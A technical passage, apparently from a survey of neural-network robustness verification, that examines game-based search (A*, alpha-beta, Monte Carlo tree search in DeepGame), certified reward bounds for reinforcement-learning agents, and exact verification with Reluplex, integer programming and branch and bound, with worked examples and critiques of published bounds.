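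A* could use a better heuristic. Kulynych and colleagues prove that, for any norm, it can use any lower bound on the distance from the current input to its nearest adversarial example. A program could, for example, compute a local Lipschitz constant around each image it visits. This would raise the scores and let the search discard more images, but each image would take longer to process.

A heuristic that overestimates the remaining cost finds adversarial examples faster. Wu and colleagues multiply their heuristic by a constant for this purpose and treat the result only as an upper bound. If the total cost is the sum of the costs of the moves and the constant is known, the result also gives a lower bound. With an admissible heuristic multiplied by 3, A* returns a cost at most three times the smallest possible cost, so a third of the returned cost is a valid lower bound. Kulynych and colleagues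 use such faster versions of A* when the exact heuristic takes a lot of computation, and keep a guarantee on the cost.

### Why the score can fail in L2

In L2, the lengths of the steps along a route do not add up to the distance between its start and end. Raising three different pixels by τ takes three steps of length τ, but the final image is only √3τ, or 1.73τ, from the original. The score is the straight-line distance from the original image to the current one plus a lower bound on the straight-line distance that remains. This sum can exceed the direct distance from the original to the target because the route through the current image may be a detour.

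A case with three input numbers shows the consequence. Measure changes from the original, which is then (0, 0, 0). Let there be two adversarial points, (τ, τ, τ) at a distance of 1.73τ and (0, −2τ, 0) at a distance of 2τ. Let the margin be the distance to the nearer of the two, so that M can be 1 and the heuristic is exact. After the first round, the list contains six inputs (all figures are in units of τ):

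| Input | Distance so far | Margin/M | Sum | Root of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −τ, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (τ, 0, 0), (0, τ, 0) and (0, 0, τ) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 1.73 |
| (−τ, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −τ) | 1 | 2.24 | 3.24 | 2.45 |

A* takes (0, −τ, 0) because its sum is the smallest. This generates (0, −2τ, 0), which also has a sum of 2. Everything else on the list has a sum of at least 2.41, so the search takes (0, −2τ, 0) next, finds that it is adversarial and returns 2τ. The point (τ, τ, τ) is a nearer adversarial example, but the search never reaches it because every route to it starts with a sum of 2.41. The returned value of 2τ is therefore not a valid lower bound. The heuristic is admissible throughout, and the error comes from adding it to a straight-line distance.

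The last column of the table shows a score that works in L2. If no move undoes another, all changes to a pixel go in the same direction, so the square of the final distance is at least the square of the distance so far plus the square of the distance still to go. With this score, the search explores the inputs at 1.73 before accepting the adversarial example at 2, and it finds (τ, τ, τ). The same argument with p-th powers covers the other norms. The score is the sum of the two distances in L1 and the larger of the two in L-infinity.

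Kulynych and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the attacker's cost as the sum of the costs of the individual steps. By that definition, (τ, τ, τ) costs 3τ and (0, −2τ, 0) costs 2τ, so A* correctly returns the second point. The definition suits an attacker for whom every change to an account has a cost. Since ages and reply counts are whole numbers, their search also covers all the inputs the attacker can use, and there is no grid error to subtract. A claim about images in L2, however, depends on the straight-line distance.

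### What a finished level proves

Wu and colleagues raise the lower bound level by level. Level t contains the images that the players can reach in t moves, and once the search has checked every image up to that level, the level's distance from the original image becomes the new bound. This assumes that all images on a level are equally far from the original. Wu and colleagues kept it in a manuscript dated May 2019, and Wu repeats it in the thesis. The assumption is true in L1 as long as no move undoes another or is cut short because a pixel reaches black or white. In L2, three moves lead to a distance of 3τ if they all change the same pixel and 1.73τ if they change three different ones. In L-infinity, the two distances are 3τ and τ.

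If there is no adversarial example up to level t, any adversarial grid point needs at least t + 1 moves, and it is nearest when each move changes a different pixel. The correct lower bounds on its distance are therefore (t + 1)τ in L1, but only √(t + 1)τ in L2 and τ in L-infinity. After eight levels, for example, the L2 bound is 3τ. The L-infinity bound does not improve until t reaches the number of pixels.

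A bound for all images, not only grid points, must also allow for the half-grid width, which is 14τ for 784 pixels in L2. This bound is positive only if √(t + 1) is greater than 14, so the search must finish at least 196 levels. Level 196 includes every way of changing 196 of the 784 pixels by one step each, which is about 10²⁴⁹ images if every pixel can either increase or decrease.

Even then, the search has not improved on a single run of the network. The grid theorem subtracts the half-grid width only if a condition on the margin holds, including at the original image. There, margin/M must be at least 14τ, so a single run already proves a radius of 14τ. Finished levels give a better bound only if √(t + 1) is greater than 28, which takes 784 levels. The number is the same in L1 and L-infinity, so in all three norms a search that relies on finished levels alone must complete as many levels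 as there are pixels before it can improve on one run.

Confining the changes to one feature reduces these numbers. For a feature of 78 pixels, the half-grid width in L2 is about 4.4τ, and the bound becomes positive after 19 levels. But level 19 still includes about 3.5 × 10²³ images.

### Alpha-beta pruning in the competitive game

Wu and colleagues apply alpha-beta pruning to the competitive game by giving each image a value alpha and each feature Player I might choose in it a value beta. Beta is the smallest alpha among the images Player II can make by a move in that feature, and alpha is the largest beta among the image's features. The program works backwards from the ends of the plays. When an image's alpha is already at least as large as the beta of the feature being examined, the program skips the remaining moves in that feature, as Ann did with the rest of the right box.

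In the cat picture, suppose the program starts with the grass and proves that the attacker needs five pixels there. For each other feature, it then needs only one adversarial example with at most five pixels, so it does not have to prove that three is the minimum in the sky. If it starts with the sky, it has to search the sky, trees and grass completely and can stop early only on the cat. With 10 features, 20 moves and three rounds, the best order takes 8,999 plays. The lower bound takes 8,000 plays and the upper bound 1,000, with one play counted in both.

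The cooperative game allows no such shortcut. As in branch and bound, a program can discard an image only if a sound bound shows that every image reachable from it is further from the original than an adversarial example already found.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the exact value only if every play it needs runs to its end. Usually the program has to stop at some depth and score the unfinished plays. The result is a lower bound if no score is larger than the true value of its position. In the published algorithm, the score is the distance already covered. This is valid if the rules forbid undoing a move, because the distance then never shrinks. Combining this distance with margin/M, by the rule that fits the norm, gives a larger score that is also valid.

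Suppose τ is 0.1 and the program stops after two moves, at an L1 distance of 0.2. Every play in the sky is unfinished, and the smallest margin/M among them is 0.1, so the sky has a value of at least 0.3. In the cat, the program finds an adversarial example at 0.2 and moves on. The value on the grid is therefore at least 0.3. If the program instead treated the unfinished plays as safe up to a limit of 1, it would report 1, although two more moves in the sky might lead to an adversarial example at 0.4. Scores that are too large can give an upper bound, but only if the program has considered every feature at each of Player I's turns.

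A program that runs out of time can leave out features it has not examined, because another option for Player I can only raise the maximum. But it must account for every move within the features it includes, because an omitted move might lower the minimum. Wu and colleagues start every beta at infinity, so a program that included an unexamined feature would count it as perfectly robust.

For the result to be a lower bound on feature robustness, Player I must also keep to one feature during the search, because switching can make the value of the game larger than the feature robustness. In the example with two numbers, a search that allows switching could correctly prove a game value of 3τ, while an attacker confined to either number needs only 2τ.

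### Monte Carlo tree search

For upper bounds, Wu and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples plays at random and gradually concentrates on the more promising ones. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Selection starts at the original image and follows moves that the search has already tried until it reaches an image without recorded successors.
2. Expansion adds the successors of that image to the tree.
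3. Simulation plays on from each successor with random choices for both players until the play ends.
4. Backpropagation passes the final image and its distance back along the route, and updates the averages and the best result at every step.

In the selection stage, a move gets a larger weight if it has led to short distances or if the search has rarely tried it. The weight is the limit d divided by the average distance, plus √(2 ln N / v), where N is the number of visits to the current position and v is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose d is 10, one move has ten visits with an average distance of 2, and another has two visits with an average of 5. Their weights are about 5.7 and 3.6. The search chooses at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks the first move 61 per cent of the time. Both players' turns use the same formula, so in the competitive game the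 search favours features with short distances, even though Player I is looking for long ones.

In the cooperative game, any adversarial example gives a valid upper bound, however it was found. More iterations can lower this bound but never raise it. A play that ends because the image has gone past the limit d does not count, since the final image may not be adversarial. The search is certain to find the nearest adversarial grid point only once it has expanded the whole tree. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the best result has not improved for a set number of iterations, such as 100, but this rule does not limit how far the result can be from the true minimum.

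Wu and colleagues also claim, with a similar proof, that the result is an upper bound in the competitive game at every stage. The claim is false because Player I also plays at random in the simulations. In the picture with the cat, Player I can guarantee a distance of five pixels by always choosing the grass. Suppose the search has tried each of the four features as a first move. A play that starts in the grass may continue with three moves in the sky and reach an adversarial example after four pixels. If the plays that start in the other features also end after at most four pixels, the largest result is 4, which is less than the true value.

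Attacking each feature separately avoids this error, and this is how Wu and colleagues describe their experiments. An adversarial example that changes only the sky gives an upper bound for the sky, and the largest of these bounds over all features is an upper bound on the feature robustness. It is not an upper bound on the value of the game in which Player I may switch features. In the example with two numbers, both separate attacks succeed at 2τ, but the value with switching is 3τ. The method also needs an adversarial example in every feature. If the search finds none in the grass, there is no upper bound yet, and no proof that the grass is robust.

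### Conditions for each guarantee

Where a row mentions M, an estimate from observed slopes is not enough.

| Guarantee | Method | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the safe radius | Monte Carlo tree search, or any other search | The final image has valid pixel values and the network misclassifies it. |
| Distance to the nearest adversarial grid point | A* | M is sound. The heuristic is zero at adversarial examples. The score is the sum in L1, the root of the sum of squares in L2 and the larger part in L-infinity. No move undoes another. |
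| Lower bound on that distance | Finished levels | The search has checked every image up to level t. The bound is (t + 1)τ in L1, √(t + 1)τ in L2 and τ in L-infinity, for t below the number of pixels. No move stops short at black or white. |
| Lower bound on the safe radius | A* or finished levels, less the half-grid width | M is sound, and the margin condition of the grid theorem holds at every grid point in the search ball. |
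| Lower bound on feature robustness, on the grid | Alpha-beta pruning | Player I keeps to one feature. The search covers every move in at least one feature. No unfinished play has a score above its true value. |
| Upper bound on feature robustness | Separate attacks | Every feature has an adversarial example that changes nothing outside it. The bound is the largest of their distances. |

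## Experiments with game search on images, videos and learning agents

Wu and colleagues built these algorithms into a tool called DeepGame and ran it on three standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Their digit network correctly classified 99.36 per cent of images outside the training data, and their photograph network 78.30 per cent.

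### The gap for a single digit

For an image of a handwritten four, Monte Carlo tree search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84. This upper bound is about 237 times the lower bound of 0.012 reported by A*. Flipping eight pixels from black to white gives a distance of about 2.84. A distance of 0.012 is invisible. With 255 brightness steps, it allows one pixel to change by three steps, or nine pixels by one step each.

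Each iteration of the tree search took minutes. A* iterations also took minutes at first but could take hours once the tree had grown.

It is unclear whether 0.012 is a proven radius. That depends on the grid spacing τ and the constant M, which Wu and colleagues don't give for this experiment. Wu's thesis reports the same figures and also omits both values. If M is sound, a single run of the network on the original image is enough to prove a radius of margin/M. The margin is at most 1, so this radius reaches 0.012 only if M is about 83 or less.

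The search could hardly have improved on that single run. A* can need 1,569 expansions to check every image two moves away, because it has to expand the original and every image one move away. In a related test on the same digit, Wu and colleagues stopped after 1,000 iterations. By then the smallest score on the list exceeds the original margin/M by a few τ at most, and the half-grid width of 14τ more than cancels that gain. Therefore, either one run could have proved the 0.012, or the figure applies only to grid points.

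The related test measured how the gap depends on the number of pixels the players may change. Wu and colleagues divided the digit into ten features and allowed changes in some of them, starting with the two smallest and adding larger ones until all ten were included. The budget was always 10 iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap widened as the number of features grew.

Part of this widening is avoidable. An attacker who may change ten features can still use an adversarial example that changes only two, so a program that keeps its earlier results never has to raise its upper bound. The lower bound may still have to fall, because the added pixels may allow a nearer adversarial example that the old proof did not cover.

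### Ten features of a photograph

For the competitive game, Wu and colleagues divided a photograph of a ship into ten features, ranked by their influence on the network's answer. They attacked each feature separately, and over three iterations the upper bound on the feature robustness in L2 fell from 2.38 to 1.94 to 1.75. The feature with the largest distance sets the bound, and it changed each time, from the fourth to the eighth to the ninth. Wu and colleagues call this feature the most robust one so far, but the search may just not have found a close adversarial example for it yet.

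The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the lower bound on feature robustness. It reports that at least one feature is robust at a distance of 0.48, but also that the lower bound for the fourth feature rose from 0.42 to 0.56. The figures conflict because a proof that one feature is robust up to 0.56 would make 0.56 a lower bound on the feature robustness.

1.75 is only three to four times as large as either figure, so the gap is much smaller than for the digit. But an average feature contains 307 of the 3,072 numbers in this image, so its half-grid width is about 8.8τ. Wu and colleagues do not say that they subtracted this width. If they didn't, the lower bounds apply only to grid points.

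Iterations took seconds to minutes for small features and up to hours for large ones. With a small limit d on the distance, the computation always finished within minutes.

In another test, on a speed-limit sign, the tree search found no adversarial example in at least one feature. Wu and colleagues conclude that a robust feature exists, but an unsuccessful random search doesn't prove that. The test does show that five of the ten features are fragile, because changing a single pixel in any of them could change the network's answer.

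### Changing as few pixels as possible

Wu and colleagues also compared DeepGame with five other attack tools. They used A* with the enlarged heuristic, so the results are only upper bounds. They counted changed pixels and set τ to 1, so that every move set a value to its maximum or minimum. They tested the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network already misclassified, with a ten-minute limit.

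| Tool | Digits: mean pixels changed | Digits: mean seconds | Photographs: mean pixels changed | Photographs: mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

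DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on digits. On photographs, L0-TRE changed slightly fewer than DeepGame and was about twenty times faster. DeepGame improved greatly on SafeCV, an earlier version of the same game that used SIFT features and Monte Carlo tree search.

DeepGame's lead over the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimisation method, is less secure. Each tool's average covers only the adversarial examples it produced, and DeepGame searched no further than 30 changes, so any image that needed more would be left out of its average instead of raising it. The comparison with JSMA is also uneven, because JSMA had to reach every wrong class in turn, which is harder than reaching any one of them.

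The same kind of search works on much larger inputs. Wu and colleagues attacked a network that won a public competition, run by the company Nexar, to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. The network was more than 90 per cent accurate. Each picture has 37,632 numbers, and changing an average of 4.85 of them altered the network's answer.

In a further test, they took 1,000 pictures, set aside those that the network already classified as green, and tried to make it classify the remaining 500 as green. They succeeded every time, with an average of 3.23 changes. Some of the 500 may have contained no traffic light, since the network also has a class for that. In one picture of a red light, changing a single pixel made the network classify it as green with 90 per cent confidence. At this size, computing upper bounds is still practical, but computing lower bounds is not.

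### Videos and text

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extended the cooperative game to networks that recognise human activities. Player I chooses an optical flow, a record of how each pixel appears to move between two consecutive frames. Player II then changes a number in it. The program applies the altered flow to the frames and runs the network on the resulting video. Gradient search, which follows the slope of the network's error, computes the upper bounds, and A* computes the lower bounds.

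For a video of a hammer throw, 20 iterations of gradient search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 5,670.31, which the network classified as front crawl with 99.86 per cent confidence. After 1,000 iterations, A* gave a lower bound of 52.95, so the distance found by gradient search is about 107 times the lower bound. These distances are between flows, so they are not directly comparable with distances between images.

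Computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame, and each later iteration took minutes. Updates to the lower bound slowed from minutes to hours as the tree grew.

One weakness of the lower bound is its heuristic. Wu and Kwiatkowska use the width of the grid, which is the same for every input on the list. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the inputs, so the search explores them by distance and doesn't use the margin.

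If each move changes one number, a single flow between frames of 224 × 224 pixels allows about 100,000 moves. After 1,000 iterations, nearly all inputs one move away are still unexpanded, and some of their successors are only √2τ from the original. The search cannot have ruled out these successors, so a bound of 52.95 would be valid on the grid only if τ was at least 37.

Extending the bound to the points in between would require at least another 112τ, far more than √2τ. Wu and Kwiatkowska nevertheless state that their bound covers every input within the distance. They also don't say how a step in the flow relates to a step in the pixels, even though the Lipschitz constant limits only the effect of changing pixels.

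Allowing only changes that brighten a whole frame at once gave a larger lower bound, 548.68 in L2 after ten iterations. Brightening two colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels by one unit is a change of about 548.69. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the bound corresponds to only one brightness step in each of two frames. Such restricted changes are easier to search because each frame has only one number to vary.

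In a 2020 study of text classifiers, La Malfa and co-authors kept tree search for the upper bounds but computed the lower bounds with relaxations, which replace the network with a simpler problem that contains all of its behaviours. A relaxation covers every point of a region at once, so this method doesn't need to subtract half a grid width or keep a list of inputs that grows with every move.

The program needs the network's weights, and its bound loosens as the relaxation approximates the network less closely. Tree search and relaxations can be combined because neither bound depends on the other.

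### A lower bound on an agent's reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward. An attacker who slightly alters one observation may cause a bad action, which leads the agent to states it would otherwise never have visited. It is therefore useful to bound the total reward as well as the smallest change to an observation that alters a single action.

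*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes such bounds for agents that estimate the future reward of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. The attacker may change every observation by up to ε in L2. To limit the effect, the agent averages its estimates over many copies of the observation, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added.

At any state, let q₁ be the average for the best action and q₂ the average for another action, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other action cannot overtake the best one until the change reaches

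(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for three actions, the second action becomes possible at 0.042 and the third at 0.068.

These thresholds define a tree of possible futures. Suppose the agent earns 10 with its best action at this state, 7 with the second and 4 with the third, and that no attack in this range can change its later actions. Its reward is at least 10 for attacks below 0.042, at least 7 for attacks between 0.042 and 0.068, and at least 4 for attacks somewhat above 0.068.

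The program starts with ε = 0 and raises it from one threshold to the next. At each threshold, it adds the new branches and finds the smallest total reward in the tree. It stops exploring a branch once the reward collected there reaches the smallest total found so far, which is correct only if later rewards cannot be negative.

The method requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent follows a fixed rule, so the attacker makes all the choices. The search has to cover all of them, as in DeepGame's cooperative game.

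The lower bound, which Wu, Li and colleagues call absolute, holds only with high probability, even though the environment is deterministic. The averages come from random samples, so each threshold has a small chance of being too high. If the thresholds at each state have at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a tree of 1,000 states can be as high as 10 per cent. The agent also uses a finite sample whenever it acts, so it may occasionally choose an action that the exact averages would rule out.

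Another of their methods, which needs no tree, adds noise to each of the H observations in a run and records the total reward of each run over many runs. An attacker who changes every observation by ε changes the run as a whole by at most ε√H. If ε√H equals the standard deviation of the noise, σ, then the 16th percentile of the rewards without an attack is a lower bound on the median reward under attack. Because of sampling error, this certificate also holds only with high probability. It applies to an agent that adds fresh noise to each observation when it acts.

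Wu, Li and colleagues tested nine training methods on two Atari games, a balancing task and a driving simulation. RadialRL achieved the best certificates in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road. In Pong, a version of table tennis, a variant of SA-MDP did best, which trains the agent to keep its preferred action when observations change slightly.

Agents' rewards under gradient attacks never fell below the certified bounds. In many cases the rewards equaled the bounds, so neither the attack nor the bound could be improved. But some methods with equal rewards under attack had very different certified bounds, which the attacks alone would not have shown. In Pong, the tree gave useful bounds only for small attacks and little noise.

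### Teams and opponents

When a system has several agents, an attacker can alter several observations at once. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members share a reward but act on their own observations.

Mu and colleagues certify each agent separately and use the smallest radius for the team. Certifying the joint action as if one agent had chosen it would give a weaker guarantee, because the joint action is less stable than each agent's action. Suppose that each of four agents independently picks its usual action in 90 per cent of noisy samples and another action in the remaining 10 per cent. All four pick their usual actions together in only 66 per cent of samples, so the formula gives a radius of 0.93σ for the joint action, compared with 1.28σ for each agent separately. The joint radius also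 limits the combined change to all four observations, whereas with separate certificates every observation can change by up to 1.28σ at the same time.

The chance of an error grows with the number of separate certificates. Four agents over 100 steps need 400 certificates, and if each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error can reach 40 per cent. Dividing the permitted error among the agents restores the guarantee for a single step, but fewer agents then pass.

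Mu and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued. For each agent, they test whether it picks its usual action at least half the time under noise. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the agent picks that action less than half the time. Suppose four agents have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.045, and the permitted rate is 5 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent equally among the agents sets a threshold of 0.0125, and only one agent passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the false discovery rate, accepts all four. However, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can then exceed 5 per cent.

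They also multiply each p-value by the agent's importance to the team. With a factor of 0.5, a p-value of 0.08 becomes 0.04 and may pass the test. The procedure's standard guarantee does not cover p-values reduced in this way unless larger factors for other agents compensate. The program drops agents that fail the test before it takes the smallest radius, so the radius reported for the team does not apply to those agents' actions.

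A changed action may not matter if a teammate can make up for it, so Mu and colleagues also search a tree for a lower bound on the team's reward. They tested two training algorithms with teams of two and four agents and reported tighter bounds than those from earlier certification methods. The size of the tree remains a problem. If an attack leaves each of four agents two possible actions, every step has 16 branches, and five steps produce more than a million paths.

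Here, the members of a team cooperate to earn a reward while an outsider attacks them, whereas in DeepGame both players work together for the attacker. The team members' rules are fixed, and only the actions that an attack can cause add branches to the tree.

If the certified agent competes against an opponent that follows a known, fixed rule, the program can treat the opponent as part of the environment, but the bound may fail once the opponent changes its strategy. A bound that holds against any opponent needs a branch for every action the opponent could take, even when no observation has been altered. Alpha-beta pruning would become useful only if the certified agent could also choose among actions during the search, because the tree would then contain both maximum and minimum steps.

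## Exact verification from the network's weights

DeepGame runs the network on one image after another and needs a Lipschitz constant to cover the inputs in between. A ReLU network consists only of weighted sums and ReLU units, so a solver can encode its equations directly. The solver then searches a given region for an input that satisfies all these equations and has a margin of zero or less. If it proves that no such input exists, the whole region is safe.

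### A network written as constraints

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its margin is h₁ − h₂, which equals 2.5 when both inputs start at 0. Can the margin fall to zero if each input may change by up to 1?

The weighted sums are easy to handle, because linear programming can minimise a linear function under thousands of linear constraints. The ReLU units are harder. A unit is on when it passes its value through and off when it outputs zero. The network is linear only where no unit switches between the two. In the example, x₁ − x₂ + 2.5 stays between 0.5 and 4.5, so h₁ is always on. But x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 2, so h₂ can be on or off. Such a unit is called unstable.

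Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built the constraint solver Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex starts from values that satisfy the linear constraints but may break the ReLU rule, such as h₂ = 1 when x₁ + x₂ = 0. It then corrects the units that break the rule, one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases, on and off, only if that unit keeps breaking the rule, so it can often finish without splitting most of the units.

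Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original proofs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task.

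Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable unit an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, four constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. For h₂, l is −2 and u is 2. Stable units don't need the variable a, so it helps to compute tight values of l and u first.

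This encoding handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues checked every test image for adversarial examples within an L-infinity radius of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of the images and proved that the rest had none.

### Why the worst case is hard

A network with k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations, and fixing one combination leaves an ordinary linear program. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a fast method that worked for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

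The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each input stands for a variable that is true (1) or false (0). The clause "A or B or not C" is false only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 for these values and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The sum of one such unit per clause is zero exactly when the formula is true.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums zero, so a fast verifier would also solve logical formulas quickly.

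The competition uses random formulas encoded in this way, with one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, because their correct answers are known in advance. The results show that proving no solution exists is harder than finding one. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT found a solution for all 50 formulas that had one but completed the proof for only 9 of the 50 that had none. Three other tools solved all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice.

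### Intervals, a relaxation and a split

Passing intervals through the network bounds the margin with the least computation. In the example, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 4.5 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is negative, so it does not prove that the margin is positive. It combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at (−1, 1), with the largest h₂, which occurs at (1, 1), although no single input gives both.

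A linear relaxation keeps track of how h₂ depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU curve lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

margin ≥ (x₁ − x₂ + 2.5) − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −0.5, at (−1, 1), which is better than −1.5 but still negative. The real network's margin at (−1, 1) is 0.5, so the negative bound is a false alarm. The relaxation allows h₂ to be 1 there, although x₁ + x₂ is 0 and the true h₂ is also 0. In the integer program, this corresponds to letting a be ½, as if the unit were half on.

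Splitting on h₂ removes the error. If the unit is off, the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5. If it is on, the margin is (x₁ − x₂ + 2.5) − (x₁ + x₂) = 2.5 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the network is safe within a distance of 1.

The same calculation works for any radius r up to 1.25:

| Method | Bound on the margin at radius 1 | Bound at radius r | Radius where the bound reaches zero |
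|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 2.5 − 4r | 0.625 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | 2.5 − 3r | 0.833 |
| Split on h₂ | 0.5 | 2.5 − 2r | 1.25 |

The true safe radius is 1.25, because the margin at (1.25, 1.25) is zero. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 2 × 2 = 4, and dividing the original margin by it gives 0.625, the same result as the intervals.

The bounds loosen further with each layer, because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. The interval bounds on the network's output are −56 and 32, while the exact range, computed by integer programming, is −33 to 18.89.

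### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

A verifier determines whether a given radius is safe, and a binary search uses these results to bound the safe radius. Suppose the search in the example starts with the range from 0 to 1.6. The verifier proves that 0.8 is safe, then 1.2. It then finds adversarial examples at 1.4 and 1.3. After these four calls, the safe radius must lie between 1.2 and 1.3, and each further call halves that range.

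If the verifier runs out of time at some radius, neither bound changes. The search can try a smaller radius, but some gap between the bounds may remain however many more calls it makes. Timeouts are most likely near the safe radius, because the smallest margin there is close to zero and only a nearly exact bound on that margin can show that it is positive.

An integer program can also minimise the size of the change directly, without a binary search, subject to the margin being zero or less. The solver then keeps a lower and an upper bound on the safe radius while it runs.

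### Branch and bound as best-first search

Real networks have many unstable units, so one split is rarely enough. Branch and bound repeats the steps of the example, as Marzari and colleagues describe:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the region is safe.
2. Otherwise, run the network at the input where the relaxed margin is smallest. If the network misclassifies that input, stop and report an adversarial example.
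3. If it was a false alarm, split the region in two, either by fixing an unstable unit as on or off or by halving the range of one input. Bound the margin on each part and discard any part with a positive bound.
4. Choose one of the remaining parts and return to step 2. If none remains, the region is safe.

A best-first search always chooses the part with the smallest bound, so that bound is a lower bound on the margin over every part still on the list, just as the smallest total on the driver's list was a lower bound on the length of the route. A relaxation contains every behaviour of the network, so the relaxed minimum on a part never exceeds the true minimum there and serves as an admissible heuristic. If a bound were too high, the verifier could discard a part that contains an adversarial example.

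*General Branch and Bound* (Nau, Kumar and Kanal, 1984) made this relation precise by defining a general procedure that includes A* as a special case. The procedure keeps a list of sets of possible solutions, splits them, and discards a set when another is certain to contain a solution at least as good. In A*, each set contains all the routes that begin with the same stretch of road, and its bound is the length of that stretch plus the heuristic.

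The analogy is limited because the bound on a part of the input region comes entirely from the relaxation, with no equivalent of the distance already driven. Also, two roads can lead to the same town, but two series of splits cannot lead to the same part, so the verifier has no duplicates to remove.

The biggest difference is when the search may stop. A* has to find the smallest total, but a verifier only has to determine whether the smallest margin is positive. If the input is safe, every part must end with a positive bound. A verifier that splits each part by a fixed rule will then examine the same parts whatever order it follows, so the best-first rule saves no work. Verifiers can therefore process many parts at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

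The way a verifier splits also determines whether it is complete. Splitting on k unstable units produces at most 2ᵏ final cases, and a linear program can solve each one exactly. Halving input ranges has no such limit and can go on forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero. Halving works well for five inputs, but halving every input of a small colour photograph just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts, or about 10⁹²⁵.

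### How current verifiers bound and split

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It starts with the margin at the output and works back through the layers, replacing every unstable unit with a straight line, until it has a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of that function over a ball follows from its slope, as for a linear classifier.

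The α in the name refers to the slopes of some of these lines. If increasing a unit's output lowers the margin, as with h₂, the verifier needs a line above the ReLU curve. If increasing the output raises the margin, the verifier needs a line below the curve, and any line h = αz with α between 0 and 1 works. The verifier adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. It can stop at any time because any slopes in this range give a valid bound.

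The β refers to multipliers that include the split constraints in the bound. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the margin is 1 + x₁ + x₂ on the part where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The minimum of this expression over the square is −1, but it occurs at (−1, −1), outside the part. The program therefore subtracts β(x₁ + x₂) from the expression, with β at least 0. This never raises the value inside the part, so the new expression's minimum over the square is still a valid lower bound on the margin there. With β = 1, the bound rises from −1 to 1.

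Neither letter has anything to do with alpha-beta pruning, which needs two opposing players. Verification, like DeepGame's cooperative game, has no opponent.

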